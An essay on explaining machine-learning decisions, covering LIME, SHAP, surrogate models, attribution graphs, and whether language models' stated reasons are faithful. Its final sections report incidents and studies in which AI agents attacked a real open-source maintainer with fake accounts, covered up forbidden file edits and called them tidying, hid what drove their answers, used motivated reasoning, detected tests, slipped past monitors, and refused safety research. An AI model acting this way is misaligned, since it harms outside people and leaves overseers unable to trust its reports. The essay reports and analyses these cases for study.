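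According to Bilodeau and colleagues, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that for each of several popular methods there is some neighbourhood in which the explanation fails to match the model. Their own result is stronger because it shows that the failure can occur in the neighbourhood the user asked about. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that rise and fall together, such as income and savings. Equally good models may rely on either one, so no ranking of all the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same from one model to the next. This may not matter to an applicant refused once by one model, but a bank that retrains its model every month could give her a different main reason each time.

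### Do the methods fail the test in Article 86?

Günther and colleagues (2025) found it hard to imagine current local methods being appropriate for regulation or high-risk uses, including under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer shows that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues had already argued against using post hoc methods to meet legal duties to explain. Two of them also worked on the 2025 paper.

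The theorems do not establish this as a claim about the law. Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision, but not one that lets the applicant work out what the model would do with other inputs. A single counterfactual might satisfy the Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR, even though it is uninformative about a complex model under Günther and colleagues' definition. Judges could reasonably accept it under Article 86 too, because it may be all the applicant needs to contest the decision.

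The theorems are more relevant to whether an explanation is "clear and meaningful" to the person who receives it. An applicant who hears that $14,000 would have been enough will probably assume that $15,000 would be too. If the bank hasn't checked this, she can't safely rely on that assumption, even though what the bank told her is true. The bank can check by running its own model, so the theorems don't justify withholding an explanation.

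Günther and colleagues take a milder position in the 2026 paper, suggesting that explanation cards could help the developer of a high-risk system meet its duty under Article 13 of the AI Act to make the system transparent enough for a bank to interpret and use its output properly. The bank could then use the card to prepare the explanation that Article 86 requires. This position seems closer to what the mathematics supports. A list of SHAP values on its own is a poor explanation to send to an applicant, but a bank that tests its model on cases close to hers can tell her which changes would have altered the decision and how far she can rely on that information.

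## Can many explanations of single predictions add up to an understanding of the whole model?

A regulator deciding whether a bank may keep using its lending model could ask for explanations of a thousand individual decisions. Even if each explanation were true and clear to the applicant who received it, whether the regulator understood the model would depend on how she combined them and on how much the model's treatment of one applicant had in common with its treatment of others.

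### Choosing which cases to read

Nobody reads a thousand explanations with care, so Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME with a way to choose a few of them, which they called submodular pick. The software computes a LIME explanation for every case in a collection and gives each feature j an importance that grows with its weights in all of them:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i. The user decides how many cases to read. The software looks for the cases whose explanations, taken together, include features with the greatest total importance. Finding the best set could take too long, so the software adds one case at a time, always the one that adds the most importance from features not yet covered. This shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

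For a text classifier, the method avoids showing ten posts whose classifications all depend on the same word. Online workers asked to pick the better of two newsgroup classifiers chose correctly more often after seeing posts selected this way than after seeing random ones.

But submodular pick is designed to cover features, not how they combine. In the bank that scores applicants with f = 2a + b + 3ab, LIME's explanation of any applicant mentions both income and collateral, so a single applicant covers both features. The regulator would need to see at least two explanations to suspect that the value of income depends on collateral. With a narrow kernel, the slope for income is about 2 for an applicant who has neither asset and about 5 for one who has both.

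### What averages hide

People often summarise SHAP explanations by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP value across everybody. The table shows these averages for the bank's score and for a simpler score, 3.5a + 2.5b, which has no interaction term.

| Applicant | Income, bank's score | Collateral, bank's score | Income, simpler score | Collateral, simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.375 | −0.875 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
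| High income only | 1.375 | −1.625 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| Collateral only | −2.125 | 0.875 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| Both | 2.125 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Average absolute value | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The averages are identical, but a high income adds 3.5 points for everyone under the simpler score, while under the bank's score it adds 2 points for someone without collateral and 5 for someone with it. The individual rows do show this difference, because low income counts for −1.375 in one applicant's explanation and −2.125 in another's, which could not happen if income had the same effect on everyone.

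The simpler score belongs to a family that statisticians call generalised additive models, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

In an additive model, the prediction is a sum of functions gᵢ(xᵢ), one for each feature. The interventional SHAP value of feature i is then gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ, whatever values the other features take. If we plot many applicants' SHAP values for income against their incomes, the points trace the income function, apart from a constant. The curves for all the features add up to the whole model, again apart from a constant. Explanations of single predictions therefore add up to an understanding of an additive model, provided they cover the range of each feature.

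Interactions spoil this. We can rewrite the bank's score as

f = 2.25 + 3.5(a − ½) + 2.5(b − ½) + 3(a − ½)(b − ½)

The last term is always 0.75 or −0.75, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. Every value in the table therefore differs by 0.375 from its value under the simpler score. These shifts go towards zero as often as away from it, so they cancel out in the averages. On a plot they appear as scatter, because applicants with the same income get different values. The regulator can easily see where the scatter comes from when there are only two features. The parole network that Zerilli discusses has 80 features, and scatter in the values for one feature could come from any of the other 79 or from several at once. Software can calculate separate values for pairs of features, but 80 features make 3,160 pairs.

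Averages also hide effects on small groups. Suppose the bank takes 3 points off the score of anyone born in a certain country. These applicants are 1% of the total, and their incomes and collateral are like everyone else's. None of them can score more than 3, so the bank, whose pass mark is 4, refuses them all. Country of birth has a SHAP value of −2.97 for each of them, larger in magnitude than any value in the table, and 0.03 for everyone else. Its average absolute value is about 0.06, a thirtieth of the figure for income, so it would look unimportant on a chart of the averages.

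### Fitting one simple model to all the cases

An engineer can also fit a single surrogate that approximates the whole model, instead of collecting local explanations. The best linear approximation of the bank's original score is 3.5a + 2.5b − 0.75, which is also what LIME produces when its kernel is so wide that it weights all inputs equally. It accounts for 89% of the variation in scores and, with a pass mark of 4, gets every decision right. A decision tree that splits on income and then on collateral does too, and it shows that an applicant needs both.

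Páez prefers surrogates to collections of local explanations because a person can follow the branches that a particular case did not take. But he requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible, and its users must be able to follow it and know where it stops being reliable. He notes that there was little research on whether people can follow surrogates. One experiment found that decision tables worked better than trees or lists of rules for questions about credit, but its participants were 51 business students. A large survey of methods for explaining opaque models contained no real experiments on how long people need to understand one.

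The reliability condition is hard to meet with a single accuracy figure. Suppose the engineer fits the two-question tree to the bank that penalises a country of birth. The tree is wrong only about people from that country who have both a high income and collateral. They make up 0.25% of applicants, so the tree agrees with the bank on 99.75% of decisions even though it leaves out the discrimination entirely.

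### Asking about every possible case

A model returns an output for any valid input, so a regulator might try to understand the whole model by testing every input. Watson and Floridi observe that someone could in principle reconstruct a model's entire behaviour by covering the input space with w-questions, which ask what would have happened if things had been different. They add that this is infeasible if any feature is continuous or if there are even a moderate number of features.

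The loan model needs four questions. A model with twenty yes-or-no features would need about a million, which a computer could manage easily. If the 80 facts in the parole network were all yes-or-no, there would be about 10²⁴ possible prisoners, and a computer testing a million per second would take 38 billion years to get through them all.

Knowing something about the model's structure greatly reduces the number of predictions needed. If the regulator knew that the parole score contained no interactions among three or more features, she could determine it completely from its values for 3,241 prisoners: one with every answer "no", 80 with a single "yes", and 3,160 with two. But the absence of larger interactions is a fact about the whole model. She could not establish it from single predictions without testing nearly every possible combination of answers, because any she left out might be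 the exception. Engineers can sometimes guarantee it by building the model so that it cannot represent larger interactions.

A complete table of answers would not amount to understanding either. Like the printout that Bob gave Alice, it would be accurate about every case but unreadable, and somebody would still have to find the patterns in it.

### Tracing one output through a language model

All these methods treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Engineers who have the model file can also examine the steps in between, but one of the main recent methods for doing this also starts from single outputs.

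A large language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Each layer typically has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes the information at each position. Single neurons are difficult to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore replaced the neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

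They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLPs do. It has far more units than the model has neurons, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active units

The penalty leaves only a few hundred units active at any position in the text. Many units respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular city. Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", a word that elsewhere in this field means a model's inputs.

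Replacing the neurons with these units produces a surrogate for the whole language model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The surrogate's most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of these prompts, which is too low to treat the surrogate as the model.

They get closer to the original model's output by working on one prompt at a time instead of on the whole model. For each prompt, they record the original model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its signals, and hold both fixed. They also add a correction wherever the units fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The result gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes inaccurate elsewhere, so the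 result has the same weakness as a gradient.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected surrogate. It has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active units, the corrections and the possible outputs. The arrow from unit s to unit t has the strength

a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, the arrows into a unit add up exactly to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then work out what the remaining units respond to, and group similar ones by hand.

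In one example, the prompt contained the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, units for "Digital" feed units that promote an acronym with D in the right place, units for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and all three paths lead to units that promote "DAG".

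Since the graph describes a surrogate, the researchers checked it by suppressing units in the original model. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good for the next layer but much worse for layers far beyond it.

Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to units that respond to text after the letter B, but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year, because that depended on where attention went, which the method takes as given. In another, someone had scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost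 every node on the scrambled words was a correction with nothing leading into it, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

Researchers outside Anthropic can try the method on other models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights.

### Why the graphs do not combine into a general circuit

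The units and the weights between them are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the general circuit from these weights, without the individual graphs, and found most of the connections hard to understand.

One reason is interference. Millions of units share the same channels, so nearly all of them have some connection to one another, including pairs that are never active in the same text. A large weight between two such units has no effect on anything the model does. To filter out these connections, the researchers multiplied each weight V by a measure of how often the two units are active together:

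adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) a(t)]/E[a(t)]

This adjustment made many more of the strongest connections intelligible, but it also filters out connections through which one unit switches another off. If unit s always switches unit t off, the two are never active together, so the average of a(s) a(t) is zero, and the adjusted weight is zero however strong the real effect.

Individual graphs have a similar gap because they show only active units. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that make it more likely to decline to answer, and familiar names suppress these units. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because they are inactive, so the graph leaves them out. The researchers found the units by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

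Overlaying many graphs is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a unit that was active in all twelve, but found none. Each unit covered only some of the contexts in which "during" comes next, so graphs of what seems to be the same behaviour contain different units.

Addition was the exception. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the units active for at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these units made sense. For example, units for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed units that promote answers ending in 5, and so do units for 7 and 8. Other units estimate the size of the answer, and the information about size and last digit combines near the end. The general circuit became readable in a domain small enough to cover completely, as we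 would expect from Watson and Floridi's remark about w-questions.

The addition study also showed how much an explanation of one output can depend on knowledge of others. To label a unit in a single graph, researchers read many other texts that activate it. When they labelled the arithmetic units from such texts alone, they made many mistakes. For example, they took a unit for "6 plus 9" to be a unit for any sum ending in 5. They found the errors only by checking the units against the full set of sums.

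### Does understanding one decision require understanding the model?

Páez would say that understanding a decision always requires some grasp of the model, because nobody can answer w-questions about the decision without it. Following Stephen Grimm, he treats understanding why as objectual understanding on a small scale. On this view, someone who understands why a model refused an applicant must grasp at least the part of the model that produced the refusal.

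Páez thinks that genuine counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works, and that changing the inputs and watching the outputs is not enough. In his later chapter, he adds that counterfactual methods show people how to change an output but not why it changes. He also thinks that people who rely on inputs and outputs alone treat the model as an oracle, and cannot tell whether the patterns it learned will hold in new data or who is to blame when it produces an unexpected harmful result.

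Zerilli thinks that brief reasons are usually enough for judging a decision, and he appeals to legal practice. He quotes Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who write that explanations given for accountability concern how certain factors led to an outcome in a specific situation, not how the system behaves overall. A court reviewing a parole decision, for example, asks what the board relied on in that case and does not require an account of how the board decides in general.

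How far Páez and Zerilli disagree depends on what Páez means by "some" understanding of the model. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it never lends to anyone without collateral. She can now answer w-questions about half of all possible applicants, so she has grasped part of the model, and in that sense Páez's claim is true. Zerilli can accept this modest claim, because he requires that reasons let people predict what the model will do with new inputs, and such reasons describe some of its general behaviour. If Páez means that she must know how the model turns inputs into outputs, the claim is much stronger, and the applicant seems to be a counterexample. She understands why she was refused, at least by everyday standards, without knowing anything about the formula.

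Páez also relies on experiments. In one, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues gave people a system's advice with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals alone did not help people identify the factor that decided the advice or predict what the system would advise in new situations. Rules helped them identify the factor but not predict the advice. This is evidence against relying on isolated counterfactuals, and it fits Buijsman's conclusion, which Páez quotes, that a counterfactual helps only if it suggests a reasonable generalisation. The experiment supports rules less strongly, because Páez himself treats the ability to predict as the mark of understanding.

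Zerilli seems right about many single decisions, but his view doesn't extend to the decision about whether to use the model. The bank that penalises a country of birth would have refused three quarters of the applicants from that country wherever they were born, because they lack a high income, collateral or both. If the bank tells one of them that she had no collateral, that reason is true, acceptable for a lender to give, and enough by itself for a refusal. A reviewer who took these refusals one at a time could approve them all, even though the bank should not be using the model.

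Páez accepts that the need for understanding varies with what is at stake. He mentions book and film recommendations, where users are content with suggestions they like and have no reason to find out how the system works. The regulator does have good reason to find out, and she can learn some of what she needs by testing the model on people who differ only in their country of birth, but she has to think of that test first. If she had read the model, she would have seen the penalty whether or not she suspected it.

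### Models simple enough to read

That is a large part of the case for Rudin's alternative, a model that people can read from the start. For example, in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of pneumonia patients' risk of death that also included some interactions between pairs of features. Doctors could look at each feature's contribution as a curve or a small chart, see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and have the engineers remove that term. They did not need to suspect asthma beforehand or have any particular patient's score explained.

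Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models predict less well. She says the evidence for it is anecdotal at best, and that companies have an interest in secrecy. Her argument, as Watson and Floridi present it, uses the statistician Leo Breiman's idea that for many problems, a large number of very different models predict almost equally well, say within 5% of the best. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If the set of good models is large, it should contain at least one that people can read.

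A model that performs "almost equally well" can still make many more mistakes. If the best model judges 90% of loans correctly, a model within 5% of it might judge only 85.5% correctly, which is 4,500 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants. Whether a readable model is worth these extra mistakes depends on who is harmed by them and on how many hidden faults people would find by reading it.

Watson and Floridi answer that the good models are not guaranteed to include a readable one. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies roughly that no learning method is best for every problem. They accept that opaque methods must also do badly on some problems. The theorem covers all possible problems, so it has little bearing on lending or parole, where engineers can train both kinds of model and compare them.

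For data in tables, such comparisons often support Rudin. Caruana and colleagues found that their additive model was as accurate as the best methods available. Dressel and Farid's two-variable formula for reoffending and the research that Räz cites also support her, although the short lists of rules for predicting strokes did slightly worse than random forests. Simpler models may still be less accurate in some cases, so a bank should measure the difference on its own records before it decides.

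Watson and Floridi also reply that opacity is partly a matter of law and business. A company may keep even a three-line formula secret, and outsiders then have to study it from its outputs like any other black box. Watson and Floridi support independent auditors who could examine models under confidentiality agreements. Secrecy is a good reason to keep developing methods that need only inputs and outputs, but it doesn't count against readable models. An auditor or court that obtains a secret formula can use it immediately, but would still need an explanation of a network with a hundred layers. This difference matters more than it did when Watson and Floridi wrote, because since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, courts and data protection authorities in the EU can require companies to hand over information they claim as a trade secret.

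A readable model also has to be small and use meaningful features. An additive model with a few dozen curves is manageable, but one with 80 features and all 3,160 of their pairs would have more charts than a regulator could absorb, even though each would be easy to understand by itself. An applicant's income is a meaningful feature, unlike the brightness of the 4,000th pixel in a photograph, so a doctor would learn nothing about a mole from a short formula in pixels. For images and ordinary language, nobody has a model that is both small enough to read and nearly as capable as a large network. People who use those networks can't follow Rudin's advice, and have to rely on tests of behaviour and on partial views of the mechanism such as attribution graphs.

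## Do these accounts hold for language models that state their own reasons?

A bank that gives a loan application to a large language model can ask for a decision and the reasons for it, and will get a paragraph much like one a loan officer would write. Watson and Floridi designed their game for supervised models that classify or score, and Zerilli limited his argument to the same models, so a language model that misreports its reasons wouldn't refute either account. But Zerilli thinks we should accept from machines the kind of reasons we accept from people, and language models produce such reasons without LIME or SHAP.

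### What changes when the model works with text

Watson and Floridi rely on models being precise, complete and forthcoming. A language model is usually not precise, because it computes a probability for each possible next token and software then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The bank might refuse an applicant on one run and approve her on the next. Watson and Floridi allow for models that predict by random sampling, because the average of their predictions converges as the number of draws grows. The bank can't average paragraphs of text, but it can run the model many times and count the refusals. It then has to explain why a refusal was likely, because chance determined whether a given run produced one.

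Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing an applicant is always her two missed payments, and an auditor runs three versions of her application 20 times each:

| Application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 18 |
| With no missed payments | 2 |
| With a different postcode | 6 |

The stated reason is true, because the refusals nearly disappear without the missed payments. But changing the postcode lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points, and the model's explanations never mention it. This is another case of counterfactual eclipse, but here the model itself produces the explanation that obscures the postcode's effect.

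A language model is still complete in the sense that only the text it receives and the random draws affect its output. But the text has no fixed list of features. A credit model has one entry for income, while a letter can convey income in many ways, so an auditor has to decide what counts as changing only the income. When the model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, its input also includes the results of its earlier actions, so one early change can alter everything that follows.

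These models are also not always forthcoming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and respond differently as a result, which a parole network with 80 numerical inputs can't do.

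### Do written reasons mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what moved the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and looked at the cases where adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one. They then measured

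share acknowledged = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges using the hint)/(all answers that switched to the hint)

The share was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, two models from early 2025. A few answers may have switched by chance, but that can't explain most of the cases in which the models didn't mention the hint. The design is strong because the experimenters added the hint themselves, so they know it made a difference without having to know how the model works.

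Reasoning that omits a hint may contain no false statements, since the model may give a sound argument for the option the hint suggested. The omission still misleads a reader who wants to know what the answer depended on. The final output can also differ from the reasoning before it. In sabotage tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this, so the problem varies between models from the same company.

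Another test asks whether a model's explanation lets people predict its answers to related questions, a property that researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, both answers are right, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The measure is

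precision = (related questions where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer)/(related questions where the explanation supports a prediction)

Yanda Chen and a different group of colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and that the explanations people found more plausible were no more precise. Those models are long out of date, but the test remains useful because it closely resembles the one Zerilli proposes.

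### The assumption of good faith

Zerilli had to assume good faith because beliefs and goals support predictions only if the agent is "rational and truthful". He imagined a parole officer who had an undisclosed connection with a prisoner and stood to gain from the prisoner's release. The officer's beliefs about reoffending would then be a poor guide to the decision. Zerilli set this worry aside for supervised models because he thought them too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. Watson and Floridi similarly wrote that deliberate deception was "not (yet)" among the harms of algorithms. By contrast, they wrote, people who discriminate usually deny it and are hard to prove wrong.

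In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking abilities of several models by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the company's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

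Liu and Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, that when someone challenged an AI agent's actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had not previously seen a model deceive a real person so severely without prompting.

Deception is therefore now one of the harms. But a model that deceives a stranger to complete a task might still give its user an honest account of what it did. A case involving early versions of Mythos Preview is closer to what Zerilli ruled out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, based on Anthropic's report, describes how the model injected code that gave it permission to edit a file it was not supposed to change, then removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying.

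Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and they seem to have occurred only in early versions of the model. The company was also fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no unrelated hidden goal. If so, the model had no ulterior motive, unlike the corrupt parole officer, but its account of its action was still false.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

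In its reasoning during the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, evidence that he was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed its misleading descriptions of real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.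 They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, from no pieces to all 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25. With 25 runs per condition, the true rate could be as low as 86% in the first condition and anywhere from about 3% to 31% in the second, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

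These runs provide the answer to a w-question that the model's own account leaves unanswered. The attack depended heavily on whether the summary expressly prohibited it, and very little on evidence about the target's identity.

Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored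 risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The run that answered the question and the run that attacked were separate continuations of the same summary. The attacking run had never given the answer it seems to contradict, so "hypocrisy" may be the wrong word for this. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 a question after every turn, it also answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although no new evidence supported this. The stated reason may therefore have played some part in the attack by the time the model acted. That would still leave unexplained why the model kept returning to that reason.

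Järviniemi and colleagues think the answer is a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. The most common, in about 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In about 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in its own security incidents.

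All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. This suggests that the errors favour finishing the task, but the maintainer really was human, so a model arguing that he was real had plenty of valid arguments to use. A comparison with a simulated target would show whether the errors always favour finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model complete its tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

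### Do these reasons pass Zerilli's test?

Mythos 5's stated reasons have the form that Zerilli asks for: they are brief, they cite beliefs and goals, and a reviewer can judge them. A reviewer who took its answers at face value would attribute to it the belief that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, and an ordinary wish to avoid both. She would predict that it would stop. With all 16 additions and no express prohibition, she would have been wrong 25 times out of 25, while random guessing would have been right about half the time.

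But the intentional stance doesn't require anyone to believe what a system reports about itself. An observer of Mythos 5's behaviour could attribute to it the goal of completing the challenge unless something expressly forbade the method. That would correctly predict all 25 runs without the prohibition and 22 of the 25 with it, or 94% overall. This figure overstates how well the explanation predicts, because the observer would have chosen the goal after seeing the results, and a fair test would need new cases. Still, beliefs and goals inferred from behaviour predict these runs much better than those the model reported.

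Zerilli's account can accommodate this, because he accepts that people need a deeper explanation when an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals doesn't predict reliably. He can't, however, keep the assumption that these models' goal is always to act on their beliefs. He may also have been guarding against the wrong failure, because if Järviniemi and colleagues are right about motivated reasoning, Mythos 5 could have reported its conclusions truthfully and still failed the other half of his condition, that the agent be rational.

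Stated reasons can be informative, however. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason its reasoning gave for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
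| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted delivery, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Their stated reasons support different predictions, because only GPT-5.5's suggests that the model might attack if the obstacles disappeared. Making the attack easier could test this. The stated reason would then serve as a hypothesis about the model, much as a LIME formula can suggest which input to change.

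### If the model plays Bob, who checks the score?

In the explanation game, Bob measures the error of his simple model g and reports it to Alice. If a language model plays Bob and explains its own decisions, its explanation replaces g, but any confidence it expresses in that explanation doesn't measure the explanation's error. The rest of the game can stay the same, but someone other than Bob has to measure the error by picking related cases, predicting the decisions from the explanation, running the model several times on each case and counting the mismatches.

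Watson and Floridi suggest a future version in which Bob has a rival, Carol, and Alice chooses between their explanations, which serve opposing interests. Carol would be useful here because she has a reason to look for cases where Bob's account fails. If Bob cites only the missed payments, Carol can change the postcode and show Alice the 6 refusals out of 20. Alice wouldn't have to trust either of them, because she could have the runs repeated.

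Carol's runs are less reliable, however, if the model can recognise a test. In the 100 scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It came up much more often with Anthropic's later models, which also attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from noticing tests. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Watson and Floridi's guarantee that the measured error approaches the true error as the sample grows assumes that the sampled cases resemble the ones Alice cares about. If the model behaves differently in tests, more test runs will give a more precise estimate of its error in tests, but not of its error in the cases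 she cares about.

Researchers can also look inside the model. When Mythos Preview described its cover-up as tidying, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates internal activity into words, and it labelled the same action a "cleanup to avoid detection". Such a label could expose a false explanation without researchers first having to guess the true one. But the label is itself an explanation and could also be wrong. To test the label, researchers would need to alter the activity it describes and see whether the behaviour changes, as they do to check attribution graphs.

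A second language model could read the first one's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, but this works badly if the reasoning presents a harmful action as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason. Their study has a related weakness, because they used Opus 5 both to run the simulations and to classify every model's responses, including its own.

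AISI discovered the July incident more simply, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. That evidence didn't depend on anything the models wrote. A bank could similarly record every application, decision and stated reason in a log the model can't edit. If the bank refuses some applicants for two missed payments but approves others with two missed payments and similar finances, the stated reason is at best incomplete, and an auditor can compare the two groups to find out what else differs.
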